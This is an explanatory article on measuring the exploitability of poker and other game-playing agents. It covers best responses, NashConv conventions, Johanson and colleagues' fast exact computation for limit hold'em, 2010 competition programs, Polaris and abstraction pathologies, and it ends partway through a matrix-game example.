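# Measuring the exploitability of game-playing agents when exact best responses are out of reach

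## Exploitability, best responses and the problem of size

The exploitability of a strategy is how much it loses, compared with optimal play, against the opponent best suited to beat it. The concept comes from game theory, and AI researchers use it to grade programs that play two-player games such as poker and Go. A program that no opponent can beat on average has an exploitability of zero. A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but most games that people play seriously have far too many situations to go through. For these games, researchers build or train opponents to win as much as they can from the program, and treat the winnings as a lower bound on its exploitability.

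The more familiar way to grade a game-playing program is a tournament. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) notes that luck blurs the results, and that program A may beat B, which beats C, which beats A. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a test against a fixed set of opponents can reward a program for exploiting their quirks even if it is highly exploitable itself. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) adds that a program trained by playing against itself has encountered only the positions that its own style of play produces, so an opponent can use legal moves to lead it into unfamiliar ones.

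### Strategies, information sets and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. Two-player poker for money is zero-sum, and so is Go if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

In this literature, a strategy gives a probability for each legal move in every situation where the player may have to act. When some information is hidden, one situation can include several possible states of the game. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards: a jack, a queen and a king. A player who holds the queen may be facing the jack or the king. Those are two different states, but the player cannot tell them apart and so must use the same probabilities in both. Game theorists call such a group of states an information set. In Go, both players see the whole board,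 so each information set contains just one state.

The probabilities matter because a predictable player of a game with hidden information is usually easy to exploit. Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example, since each player chooses without seeing the other's choice. In games where everything is visible, a player can always play optimally without randomising.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each player, such that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Every finite game has at least one. In a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria give the players the same average payoffs, and what a player gets on average at equilibrium is the game value for that player's seat. Write u₁(x, y) for the average winnings of seat 1 when seat 1 plays strategy x and seat 2 plays strategy y, and v₁ for the game value of seat 1. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

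max over x of [ min over y of u₁(x, y) ] = min over y of [ max over x of u₁(x, y) ] = v₁

The left side is the most seat 1 can guarantee against an opponent who knows seat 1's strategy and replies as harmfully as possible. The middle expression is the lowest value to which seat 2 can hold seat 1. Since the two are equal, a player with an optimal strategy could announce it in advance without losing anything.

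The values of the two seats cancel (v₂ = −v₁), so a player who follows an equilibrium strategy in both seats cannot lose on average to anyone. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, calls this arguably the most appealing property of optimal play. But an equilibrium player may well fail to punish an opponent's mistakes.

### Best responses, and an example with three moves

Now take one agent, the tested agent, and hold its strategy fixed. Call that strategy σ₁ when the agent sits in seat 1. A best response to it is a strategy for seat 2 that wins as much as possible on average:

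b₂ = the strategy y that makes u₂(σ₁, y) largest

The exploitability of the tested agent in seat 1 is the game value minus what the agent gets against that best response:

exploitability in seat 1 = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂)

Exploitability is never negative, because no strategy can guarantee more than the game value, and it is zero exactly when the strategy is optimal.

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time, and the game value is 0 because the game is the same for both players. Suppose the tested agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. A responder that always plays paper beats rock half the time, loses to scissors a quarter of the time and otherwise ties, so it averages 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. Always playing rock averages 0 against this agent, and always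 playing scissors averages −0.25. A responder that mixes its moves gets a weighted average of these three results, so it cannot do better than 0.25. Always playing paper is therefore a best response, and the agent's exploitability is 0.25.

The table gives the responder's average winnings per game against three agents.

| Tested agent | Constant rock | Constant paper | Constant scissors | Equilibrium player | Exploitability |
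|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% rock, 25% paper, 25% scissors | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Always rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that always plays rock is as bad as an agent can be in this game, since it loses every time to constant paper, yet on average it ties with both the perfect player and the 50-25-25 agent. A tournament among the three agents in the table would therefore end, luck aside, in a three-way draw. Johanson and colleagues found the same problem with real poker programs, which had close match results but differed widely in exploitability.

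Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find, or how often an ordinary opponent would find it by chance. Schmid gives the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play. Most people would call it a better player than a program that always resigns, but the two have the same exploitability, because the measure is close to all-or-nothing in a game without chance or hidden information.

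### Hold'em and its unit of account

Much of the work on exploitability has used Texas hold'em, particularly the two-player form, called heads-up. Each hand opens with two forced bets, a small blind from the dealer and a big blind, twice as large, from the other player. Each player then gets two private cards, and a round of betting follows. Three public cards come next (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. On each turn, a player may fold and give up the pot, call (match the opponent's bet, or check if there is nothing to match), or raise. If neither player folds, the pot goes to the player with the better five-card hand, made from their two private cards and the five public ones.

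In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet and allow at most four bets in a round, with the big blind counting as the first bet of the opening round. In no-limit hold'em a player may bet any whole number of chips from a minimum up to everything they have left. The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, has used both forms. It resets the players' chips after each hand, so every hand is a separate play of the same game.

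Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, or mbb/g (some papers write mb/g or mbb/h). Johanson and colleagues quote a rule of thumb among professionals that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/g.

A second reference point is an agent that always folds. It loses the small blind (500 mbb) on every hand as dealer and the big blind (1,000 mbb) on every hand in the other seat. It never puts in another chip, so no opponent can take more from it, and its average loss to a best response is 750 mbb/g. An agent whose exploitability exceeds 750 mbb/g would do better, in the worst case, by folding every hand. Johanson and colleagues put the exploitability of an agent that always raises at about 3,698 mbb/g.

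### Two seats and a factor of two

The formula for exploitability includes the game value, which is normally unknown in a large game. In poker, this value is not zero for either seat. Bowling and colleagues eventually showed that the dealer in limit hold'em wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/g when both sides play optimally, but for years before that, researchers had to measure agents without knowing the game value.

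The way round the problem is to measure the agent in both seats. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be its strategies in seats 1 and 2, and b₁ and b₂ the best responses against it from each seat. Its average exploitability is

½ [ v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂) + v₂ − u₂(b₁, σ₂) ]

The two game values add up to zero and drop out. The tested agent's losses are the responder's winnings, so what remains is

exploitability = ½ [ u₂(σ₁, b₂) + u₁(b₁, σ₂) ]

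Exploitability is the average of what a best response wins from the two seats. Suppose it wins 0.30 per game from seat 1 and loses 0.10 from seat 2. The exploitability is then (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10. If the game is worth 0.25 to seat 1, the responder has gained 0.05 over the game value in that seat and 0.15 in the other, which average 0.10. If the game is worth 0.12 to seat 1, the gains are 0.18 and 0.02, which also average 0.10.

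The same two numbers also bound the unknown value. A best response always wins at least the value of its seat, so in this example v₁ is at most 0.30 and v₂ is at most −0.10, which means v₁ is at least 0.10. Bowling and colleagues bounded the dealer's advantage this way, using a strategy so close to optimal that the two bounds nearly met.

Many papers report a related quantity, NashConv. It adds up, over the players, how much each could gain by switching from its current strategy to a best response:

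NashConv = [ u₁(b₁, σ₂) − u₁(σ₁, σ₂) ] + [ u₂(σ₁, b₂) − u₂(σ₁, σ₂) ]

In a zero-sum game the two subtracted terms cancel, so NashConv equals the best responses' total winnings. This is twice the seat-averaged exploitability, 0.20 in the example above.

The two names cause trouble because papers don't use them consistently. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave the formula for the sum and noted that it is called exploitability in two-player games. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, divides the sum by the number of players before using that name. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023) goes back to the undivided sum. To reproduce earlier results, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021) first had to convert the published figures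 to a common scale. The safest practice is to state the definition explicitly, as Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) do in *StratFormer*, where they report NashConv divided by two.

The figure for an agent that always folds shows which convention a table uses. Johanson and colleagues list it as 750 mbb/g, while Timbers and colleagues, who report NashConv for limit hold'em, list it as 1,500. A reader who compares other figures from the two papers without adjusting for this difference will overstate the later agents' exploitability by a factor of two.

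### Why any opponent gives a lower bound

Finding a best response is simpler than finding an equilibrium, where each of two players has to anticipate the other. Once the tested agent's strategy is fixed, its moves can be treated as random events with fixed probabilities, like the shuffling of the deck. Its hidden cards can be treated the same way, because a responder that has the agent's strategy can work out from each bet how likely every possible hand is. The responder is then a single decision-maker facing chance. Lanctot and colleagues describe this as a form of Markov decision process, the standard setting of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards). Any method for that setting can be used to look for a best response. If the game is small enough, a program can also find one exactly by working backwards from the ends of the game and choosing the most profitable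 move at each of the responder's information sets.

When the search for a best response falls short, its result is still worth something. Let r₂ be any legal strategy for seat 2. Then

u₂(σ₁, r₂) ≤ max over y of u₂(σ₁, y) = u₂(σ₁, b₂)

because r₂ is itself one of the strategies over which the maximum runs. The same holds in the other seat, so any responder's winnings, averaged over both seats, are a lower bound on the tested agent's exploitability.

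This argument holds however the responder was produced, whether by a week's training, a crude rule of thumb, or a search that used a poor approximation of the tested agent's strategy. A bad method weakens the bound but does not make it false. The responder may know the tested agent's full strategy, since a best response is by definition chosen with that knowledge. But it must be a strategy in the actual game. A responder that could see the agent's hidden cards would win more than any legal opponent could, so its winnings would not give a valid bound. It must also play both seats, because the dealer has an advantage in limit hold'em. A perfect player earns more than 80 mbb/g as the dealer against another perfect player, so winning 80 mbb/g from that seat does not show that the agent is exploitable.

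A responder's average winnings give only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the responder loses on average, the bound is negative and adds no information, since exploitability is always at least zero. In rock-paper-scissors, a researcher who tried only constant rock and constant scissors against the 50-25-25 agent would break even with rock and lose with scissors on average, and would miss the 0.25 that constant paper wins. A low positive bound is also ambiguous, because the agent may be hard to beat or the responder may be poor at beating it.

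The inequality concerns true averages, but for large games researchers often have to estimate these from a finite number of hands, which adds noise. Bowling and colleagues cite a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds for a single hand of limit hold'em. After 100,000 hands, the 95% confidence interval still extends about 31 mbb/g to either side of the estimate, which is large compared with a professional's target of 50 mbb/g.

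Measuring exploitability also assumes that the tested agent has a fixed strategy. Some programs compute their moves during play, and what they do in one game can depend on what they computed in earlier ones. Schmid describes a program that keeps running a solver between moves and always acts on an optimal strategy from that solver. Such a program can still be highly exploitable, because moves taken from different optimal strategies need not combine into a single optimal strategy. For programs of this type, either the measurement applies to a frozen version, or the responder has to treat the whole series of games as one larger game.

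### How large the games are

None of these bounds is necessary for small games. The experiments in *StratFormer* use Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards, two betting rounds and 936 information sets, where a computer can easily compute exact best responses. *NashDreamer* (2026) also reports exact NashConv, calculated by traversing the entire game and weighting every chance event by its true probability.

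Full-size hold'em is another matter. Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the information sets of the competition's games. For limit hold'em the count fits on a few lines, because in each round one can multiply the number of ways the cards can look to one player by the number of betting situations:

- First round: 1,326 private hands × 8 betting situations = 10,608
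- Flop: 25,989,600 card combinations × 7 × 10 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁹
- Turn: about 1.2 × 10⁹ card combinations × 7 × 9 × 10 ≈ 7.7 × 10¹¹
- River: about 5.6 × 10¹⁰ card combinations × 7 × 9 × 9 × 10 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁴

The 7 and the 9s are the numbers of betting sequences that lead from one round to the next, and the 8 and the 10s are the numbers of decision points within a round. The total is about 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, nearly all of them on the river. An observer who could see both hands would distinguish about 3.16 × 10¹⁷ states.

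No-limit hold'em does not factor as neatly, because the legal bets in one round depend on how many chips were bet in earlier rounds. Johanson counted about 6.4 × 10¹⁶¹ information sets in the version that the competition adopted in 2010, which has blinds of $50 and $100 and gives each player $20,000. Merging hands that differ only by an irrelevant swap of suits reduces the count to 2.8 × 10¹⁶⁰, close to the round figure of 10¹⁶⁰ that Timbers and colleagues give. The betting can go about 10⁹⁵ different ways before the first public card appears.

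Much of that size comes from how finely players can vary their bets. The 2009 version of the game had blinds of $1 and $2 and gave each player $400, so the stacks were just as deep, at 200 big blinds, but it had only about 1.4 × 10⁴⁸ information sets. The number rose to 10¹⁶¹ because players could choose among up to 20,000 bet sizes, where they previously had at most 400. Johanson remarks that telling a $99 bet from a $101 bet is unlikely to help anyone much. This is the reason for abstraction, which means solving a smaller version of a game with similar hands or bets grouped together. However, a responder in the real game can still make bets that the abstraction leaves out.

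Go is larger still, with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ decision points in the estimate that Timbers and colleagues use. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) computed the exact number of legal positions on the full 19-by-19 board in *Combinatorics of Go*. Go has no hidden cards, so its size comes from the very large number of ways to arrange stones.

The textbook calculation of a best response visits every state of the game once. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this would take ten years for limit hold'em at three billion states per second. They used an earlier count of 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states; the 2013 count reduces the time to a little over three years. At the same speed, no-limit hold'em in its 2010 form would need about 10¹⁵⁵ seconds, which no conceivable hardware could make practical. For limit hold'em, a better-organised calculation and a few dozen processors might be enough.

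## Limit hold'em agents of 2010: exact measurement of a full-size poker game

From 2003, researchers wrote programs that played limit hold'em by approximating an equilibrium, and in 2008 one of these programs beat a team of professionals. But nobody knew how exploitable the programs were. Johanson (2016) recalls in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* that newer programs beat older ones, but it was unclear whether exploitability was falling.

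In 2011 Johanson and colleagues published a method that computes an exact best response to a limit hold'em strategy in just over a day on 72 processors. It gives the same answer as the textbook calculation, which would have taken years. They ran it on more than three dozen strategies, using about ten processor-years in total.

### The ordinary calculation

To compute a best response, a program needs the tested agent's complete strategy. It puts the responder in one seat and treats the game as a tree that branches at each deal and each betting action.

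As the program moves down the tree, it keeps a list of reach probabilities, one for each hand the agent might hold. Each entry is the probability that the cards and the agent's own choices lead to the current point with that hand. When the agent bets, the program multiplies each entry by the probability that the agent bets with that hand, so the entries for hands it rarely bets shrink towards zero.

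When a hand of poker ends, the program multiplies the responder's payoff against each of the agent's possible hands by the reach probability of that hand, and adds up the results. It then works back towards the start of the game. Where the responder has a choice, the program keeps the action with the highest value. Where the agent acts or a card is dealt, it adds the values of the branches, since the reach probabilities already weight them. The value at the start of the game is the average amount a best response wins from that seat. The program repeats this for the other seat and averages the two values.

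This procedure visits each state only once, but it still repeats a lot of work. The responder's own cards are part of the path through the tree, so the program follows the same betting separately for each of the 1,326 hands the responder might hold. Each time, it looks up the same probabilities in the agent's strategy. These look-ups are slow because a strategy for a large game can fill many gigabytes of disk space.

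### One pass for all the responder's hands

The agent cannot see the responder's cards, so its betting cannot depend on them. At any point in the betting, the list of reach probabilities is therefore the same whatever the responder holds. (In hold'em this needs a correction, because two players cannot hold the same card.)

Johanson and colleagues use this to walk a much smaller tree of public states. A public state in hold'em consists of the betting so far and the cards on the table. The program still passes down one list of reach probabilities for the agent's hands, but it now returns a list of values, one for each hand the responder might hold. At the responder's decisions, it compares the lists for the different actions entry by entry and picks the best action for each hand.

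The same approach works in other games if one can group their states into public states that form a tree. Each information set must lie entirely within one public state, and no public state may mix finished games with unfinished ones.

The slides of a talk by Johanson and colleagues include a small example, shown here with the stakes doubled so that all bets are whole chips. Each player puts in 1 chip and gets one card, which is equally likely to be a 2 or a king, regardless of the other player's card. The tested agent acts first and may check or bet 1 chip. If it checks, the responder may check, which leads to a showdown, or bet 1 chip. A player who faces a bet may call or fold. The higher card wins and equal cards split the pot. The winner of a showdown gains 2 chips if someone bet and 1 chip otherwise, and a player who folds loses 1 chip.

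Suppose the agent bets 25% of the time with a 2 and 90% of the time with a king, and calls with the same probabilities when it checks and the responder bets. The reach probabilities start at 0.5 for each card. After a bet they are 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for the 2 and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for the king. After a check they are 0.375 and 0.05. The table gives the responder's value for each way the game can end.

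| How the game ends | Agent's reach with a 2 | Agent's reach with a king | Value if the responder has a 2 | Value if the responder has a king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent bets, responder calls | 0.125 | 0.45 | −0.90 | 0.25 |
| Agent bets, responder folds | 0.125 | 0.45 | −0.575 | −0.575 |
| Both check | 0.375 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.375 |
| Agent checks, responder bets, agent calls | 0.094 | 0.045 | −0.09 | 0.188 |
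| Agent checks, responder bets, agent folds | 0.281 | 0.005 | 0.286 | 0.286 |

In the first row, for example, a responder holding a 2 ties when the agent has a 2 and loses 2 chips when the agent has a king, which gives −2 × 0.45 = −0.90.

The program now works backwards. When the agent bets, a responder with a 2 does better to fold (−0.575) than to call (−0.90), while a responder with a king should call (0.25). The list of values for this branch is (−0.575, 0.25).

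When the agent checks, the value of betting is the sum of the last two rows, because the agent may either call or fold. The sum is 0.196 with a 2 and 0.474 with a king. Both are higher than the values for checking, so the best response bets with either card. The bet with a 2 is a bluff, which works because an agent that has checked holds a 2 in 88% of cases and folds to a bet about two-thirds of the time.

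The agent chooses whether to bet or check at the start, so the program adds the two lists. The total is −0.379 when the responder holds a 2 and 0.724 when it holds a king. The responder gets each card half the time, so a best response wins (−0.379 + 0.724) / 2 ≈ 0.17 chips per game from this seat.

The ordinary calculation would have gone through the five rows once for each of the last two columns, looking up the agent's probabilities each time. In hold'em there can be 1,326 such columns. If look-ups took all the computing time, sharing them would make the calculation up to 1,326 times faster. Johanson and colleagues estimate that the actual speedup was about 110 times.

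### Scoring a showdown without comparing every pair

Evaluating showdowns with lists of hands takes a lot of computation. Once all five public cards are on the table, 47 cards remain, and a player could hold any of 1,081 pairs of them. Matching each of the responder's possible hands against each of the agent's takes more than a million comparisons per showdown.

In poker, though, the payoff at a showdown depends only on which hand is stronger. To value one of the responder's hands, the program needs only the total reach probability of the agent's weaker hands and the total for its stronger hands. If it sorts the hands by strength first, it can update both totals as it moves up the list.

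The slides illustrate this with six hands in three tied pairs. From weakest to strongest, the agent's reach probabilities are 0.05 and 0.10, then 0.10 and 0.05, then 0.10 and 0.10, for a total of 0.50. Let the winner gain 1 chip.

- For the weakest pair, the program takes the pair's own 0.15 out of the total, which leaves 0.35 for stronger hands. There are no weaker hands, so each hand in the pair is worth −0.35.
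- For the middle pair, stronger hands account for 0.20 and weaker hands for 0.15, so each hand is worth −0.05.
- For the strongest pair, weaker hands account for 0.30 and nothing is stronger, so each hand is worth 0.30.

The program handles each hand a fixed number of times, so doubling the number of hands doubles the work, whereas comparing all pairs would quadruple it.

The remaining complication is that the agent cannot hold a card that is in the responder's hand. Johanson and colleagues correct for this with the inclusion-exclusion principle. Of the 1,081 possible hands, 46 contain the responder's first card and 46 contain the second. The hand with both cards is in both groups, so subtracting the two groups removes it twice, and it has to be added back once. That leaves 1,081 − 46 − 46 + 1 = 990 hands, the number of pairs that the other 45 cards can form. The program does the same calculation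 with reach probabilities instead of counts.

The values are identical to those from comparing every pair of hands, and the program computes them 7.7 times faster in hold'em, including the time spent sorting. It sorts the hands only once for each set of five public cards, because every betting sequence that ends in a showdown on those cards can use the same order. The calculation also no longer visits every state, because a state specifies both players' hands and the program never examines the pairs one by one.

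### Equivalent suits and independent parts

No suit in poker outranks another. A flop of the ace, king and queen of spades is strategically the same as the ace, king and queen of hearts, so the program can analyse one of the four versions and give it four times the weight. Doing this throughout reduces the 22,100 possible flops to 1,755 and makes the whole public tree 21.5 times smaller. The shortcut is valid only if the tested agent also plays equivalent situations identically. Otherwise, the program would have to traverse the full tree.

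Finally, Johanson and colleagues divided the game tree among processors. Each part covers everything that follows a given flop and a given opening round of betting. To analyse a part, a processor needs only the list of reach probabilities at its start, and it returns only a list of values. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, so there are 7 × 1,755 = 12,285 parts for each seat and 24,570 for both. Each part took about four and a half minutes, and all of them together took 76 processor-days. Combining the results took less than a minute.

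The factors of 110, 7.7 and 21.5 multiply to about 18,000. By this rough estimate, the calculation would have taken about 3,800 processor-years without the first three improvements, or more than fifty years on the same 72 processors.

### Exact scores

Johanson and colleagues started with some very simple agents, whose scores are exact except for rounding error. An agent that always calls has an exploitability of 1,163 mbb/g, worse than the 750 for always folding, because a responder can check its bad hands and bet its good ones, and the agent will call every bet. An agent that calls half the time and raises half the time scores 2,407, and the slides give 3,466 for a uniformly random player. Always raising scores about 3,698. This figure provided a check on the method, because it matches, after a change of units, one that a contributor to a poker forum had worked out independently in 2007.

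They then measured seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with help from the people who wrote them. The competition ranked its entrants in two ways. The program with the highest total winnings won the total bankroll event. The instant run-off eliminates the program with the lowest total in each round, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

The table combines the exploitability scores, match results from Johanson's thesis, and the run-off order published by the University of Auckland. All winnings are in mbb/g, with 95% confidence intervals. The two versions of Hyperborean are the University of Alberta's entries for the two events, and the one marked TBR did not play in the run-off.

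| Agent | Place in run-off (of 13) | Won against Rockhopper | Won against PULPO | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3 | −3 ± 2 | 2 ± 4 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | – | −1 ± 4 | 9 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2 | −7 ± 2 | 1 ± 5 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1 | – | 7 ± 5 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | 7 | −37 ± 6 | −32 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 5 | −9 ± 2 | – | 399 |
| Littlerock | 10 | −77 ± 5 | −125 ± 5 | 422 |

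(The thesis gives slightly different margins for Rockhopper against PULPO from the two sides, 7 and 9, but the difference is within the error.)

All seven agents were less exploitable than an agent that folds every hand. But even the best would lose 135 mbb/g to a best response, more than two and a half times what a strong professional aims to win. The scores cover only programs whose authors cooperated, so they leave out Slumbot and Sartre, which came fourth and sixth in the run-off.

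### Tournament results and exploitability

Rockhopper won the run-off, but its exploitability was more than twice that of Hyperborean.IRO, which came third. In the matches the thesis reports, Rockhopper, GGValuta, PULPO and the two Hyperboreans all finished within 10 mbb/g of one another. Their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb/g, and nobody could have inferred those figures from the match results.

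These matches also show how weak a lower bound can be when the responder is just another good player. None of the other six programs won money from Rockhopper, so their matches with it give no useful bound, although a best response would win 300 mbb/g. Rockhopper won 37 mbb/g against GS6, about an eighth of GS6's exploitability. The best bound in the group comes from PULPO, which won 125 mbb/g against Littlerock, only 30% of Littlerock's exploitability.

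PULPO won the total bankroll event, ahead of Hyperborean.TBR, according to the Computer Poker Research Group (2010), the University of Alberta team behind Hyperborean. Yet a best response would win 399 mbb/g from PULPO, nearly three times as much as from Hyperborean. Unlike the other six, PULPO did not aim for an equilibrium. It played a pure strategy, meaning it never randomised, and according to Johanson and colleagues its design traded higher exploitability for larger winnings against weak opponents.

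The match results fit that description. Against Littlerock, the weakest of the group, PULPO won 125 mbb/g, while Rockhopper, GGValuta and Hyperborean.IRO won between 70 and 77. PULPO lost slightly to Rockhopper and roughly broke even with the other two. A program with this profile does well when total winnings against the whole field decide the winner. It does less well in a run-off, where the weak opponents are eliminated first. PULPO came fifth in the run-off.

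The tournament is still a reasonable test of how a program does against the opponents who enter, and low exploitability is neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well against them. Aiming for an equilibrium also does not guarantee low exploitability. Littlerock was designed to approximate an equilibrium, yet it was the most exploitable of the seven programs, more so than PULPO, the only one not designed to be unexploitable.

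Johanson repeated the exercise with four programs from the 2012 competition, where exploitability and match results agreed better than in 2010. Slumbot had the lowest exploitability, at 91 mbb/g, and won both limit events. Hyperborean.IRO scored 106 and lost to Slumbot by only 4 mbb/g. But ZBot, at 249, lost to Slumbot by 21 mbb/g, while the more exploitable Littlerock, at 324, lost by 18. Programs with similar match results could still have quite different exploitability.

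### Polaris and the professionals

The University of Alberta's program Polaris had beaten professionals in 2008. Its opponents were seven specialists in heads-up limit hold'em, including Matt Hawrilenko, whom many professionals considered the best in the world at the game. In each of six matches, two professionals sat in separate rooms and each played 500 hands against an independent copy of Polaris. The organisers dealt the same cards in both rooms with the seats reversed, so that any good cards the human got in one room went to Polaris in the other.

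Polaris won three matches, lost two and tied one. Over all 6,000 hands it finished a little over 30 mbb/g ahead. Ho's newspaper report, *U of A computer wins poker competition*, quotes Michael Bowling, the head of the team, as saying that Polaris was without question playing at the level of the best humans.

The result itself was weaker evidence than that. The paired deals reduce luck, but Johanson puts the remaining standard deviation at about 1,800 mbb/g for each pair of hands. After 500 pairs, the 95% confidence interval is still about ±160 mbb/g, and none of the six results was statistically significant. He later reanalysed the matches with a method that removes much of the luck by also scoring other hands that Polaris could have held in the same situations. A technical error had left one match without the necessary records. Polaris came out ahead in four of the other five, three of them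 by a statistically significant margin. This is fairly good evidence that Polaris deserved to win.

Polaris switched between five strategies during the matches, according to how its opponent was playing. Johanson and colleagues measured each one separately:

- Orange: 227 mbb/g
- Peach: 228 mbb/g
- Pink: 235 mbb/g
- Red: 257 mbb/g
- Green: 264 mbb/g

Pink was an approximate equilibrium for a simplified version of the game, and the other four came from versions with slightly altered payoffs. The scores apply to these five fixed strategies. Johanson and colleagues give no score for Polaris as a whole, which had no single fixed strategy. An opponent that could not tell which of the five it was facing would find it harder to exploit any of them fully.

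Even so, a best response to any of the five would win more than four times a professional's target of 50 mbb/g. Johanson calls Polaris "shockingly exploitable" by human standards, although some of the world's best human players had just failed to beat it.

The two facts are compatible because finding a best response requires the agent's complete strategy, which no human opponent had. Human opponents see only the agent's bets, and its cards at a showdown. Johanson and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that an adversary without the complete strategy in advance could win even the 135 mbb/g available against Hyperborean. They did not test this, but the noise in the game alone makes it plausible. With a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds per hand, an opponent already playing the perfect counter-strategy would need more than 5,000 hands to clearly distinguish its winnings from luck,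 and far more if it had to discover that strategy by trial and error.

The only large sample of people playing against Polaris comes from a play-money website, where the 2008 version played about 530,000 hands and won 120 ± 14 mbb/g. Most of these opponents were presumably amateurs, so the result does not show how well a determined expert could have done over the same number of hands.

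## Abstraction and the solving of limit hold'em

Most of the poker programs whose exact scores appear above played strategies from approximate equilibria of a smaller game. Until 2014 nobody could solve limit hold'em, so researchers solved a smaller version of it, called an abstraction, and used the solution in the real game. A strategy can be close to perfect in the abstraction and still lose hundreds of mbb/g in the real game.

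### Two games, two measures of exploitability

In the procedure Johanson describes, the designer groups similar hands, a computer solves the resulting smaller game, and during play the agent looks up which group its cards belong to and follows the probabilities computed for that group.

For the second step, the most common algorithm was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), introduced in 2007. The program plays against itself over many iterations. For each action at each information set, it keeps a running total of regret, which is roughly how much more it would have won by always taking that action there. In the next iteration, it chooses among the actions with positive regret, with probabilities proportional to their regret. The average of all the strategies it has used approaches an equilibrium.

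That equilibrium belongs to the abstract game, where the opponent also sees only groups of hands. Exploitability in the abstract game is what a best response wins under that restriction, and it measures how far the solver's strategy is from equilibrium there. Real exploitability is what a best response wins when it can use its exact cards and every legal bet. The restricted response is also legal in the real game, so the abstract figure, averaged over both seats, is a lower bound on the real one. Running CFR for longer can bring the abstract figure arbitrarily close to zero without necessarily reducing the agent's real exploitability.

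### Smallbot and best responses within abstractions

Before 2011, researchers could compute best responses only inside abstractions. Zinkevich, Bowling and Burch (2007), in *A New Algorithm for Generating Equilibria in Massive Zero-Sum Games*, did this for a program they called SmallBot2298.

In each round, its abstraction ranked hands by their chance of beating a random hand and divided them into five equally likely groups. Over four rounds this gives 5⁴ = 625 sequences of groups. The abstraction also allowed only three bets per round, while the real game allows four. If an opponent made a fourth bet, the program called and then played on as if that bet had not happened.

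Zinkevich and colleagues computed best responses in four versions of the game. The program always used its five groups, while the responder could use five or ten. The figures are converted here from small bets, which equal one big blind in limit hold'em.

| What the responder could use | Winnings of a best response (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| Five groups per round, three bets | 10.6 |
| Five groups per round, four bets | 26.5 |
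| Ten groups per round, three bets | 52.8 |
| Ten groups per round, four bets | 64.8 |

(The paper's separate figures for the two seats in the last row average 69, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

Zinkevich and colleagues took these results as a sign that the program was hard to exploit and that refining this kind of abstraction further would bring diminishing returns. But the responder's winnings rose sixfold from the first row to the last, and even the last responder distinguished hands only by which tenth they fell into. Bowling and colleagues later reported an exploitability of 298 mbb/g for the University of Alberta's competition entry from the same year. Smallbot's exploitability was probably in the hundreds as well.

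### Finer abstractions that gave worse strategies

As computers and algorithms improved, researchers solved larger abstractions, expecting the resulting strategies to be less exploitable. The competition seemed to support this, since the program with the largest abstraction usually won. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) tested the assumption in Leduc hold'em, where researchers could calculate exploitability exactly.

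The Leduc deck has two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card, and one public card follows. In the coarser abstraction, players could tell whether their private card was a king, but not whether it was a jack or a queen. In the finer one, they could distinguish all three. In both, players could tell only whether the public card paired their private card. The finer abstraction was a strict refinement, meaning that it allowed every strategy of the coarser one and others.

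The table shows the exploitability of the first player's strategy in the full game, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

| What the tested player could distinguish | What its opponent could distinguish during solving | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| King or not | King or not | 272.2 |
| Jack, queen, king | Jack, queen, king | 359.9 |
| Everything | Jack, queen, king | 491.0 |
| No private card until the public card | Everything | 219.3 |
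| King or not | Everything | 69.0 |
| Jack, queen, king | Everything | 55.2 |

Refining the abstraction for both players raised exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. Letting the tested player see all the cards while its opponent stayed abstracted raised it to 491.0. A player that started each hand without knowing its own card was less exploitable than any of these, if the solver had trained it against an opponent with full information.

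An abstract game can have many equilibria, some more exploitable than others, so the solver might have found a bad one in the finer game. Waugh and colleagues checked this by computing the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstraction. The finer game's was still more exploitable, at 357.7 compared with 272.2 for the coarser game's. They found similar reversals when they added bet sizes in a no-limit version of Leduc.

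They explain the effect with a much simpler game. One player picks a row, the other picks a column at the same time, and the table gives the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

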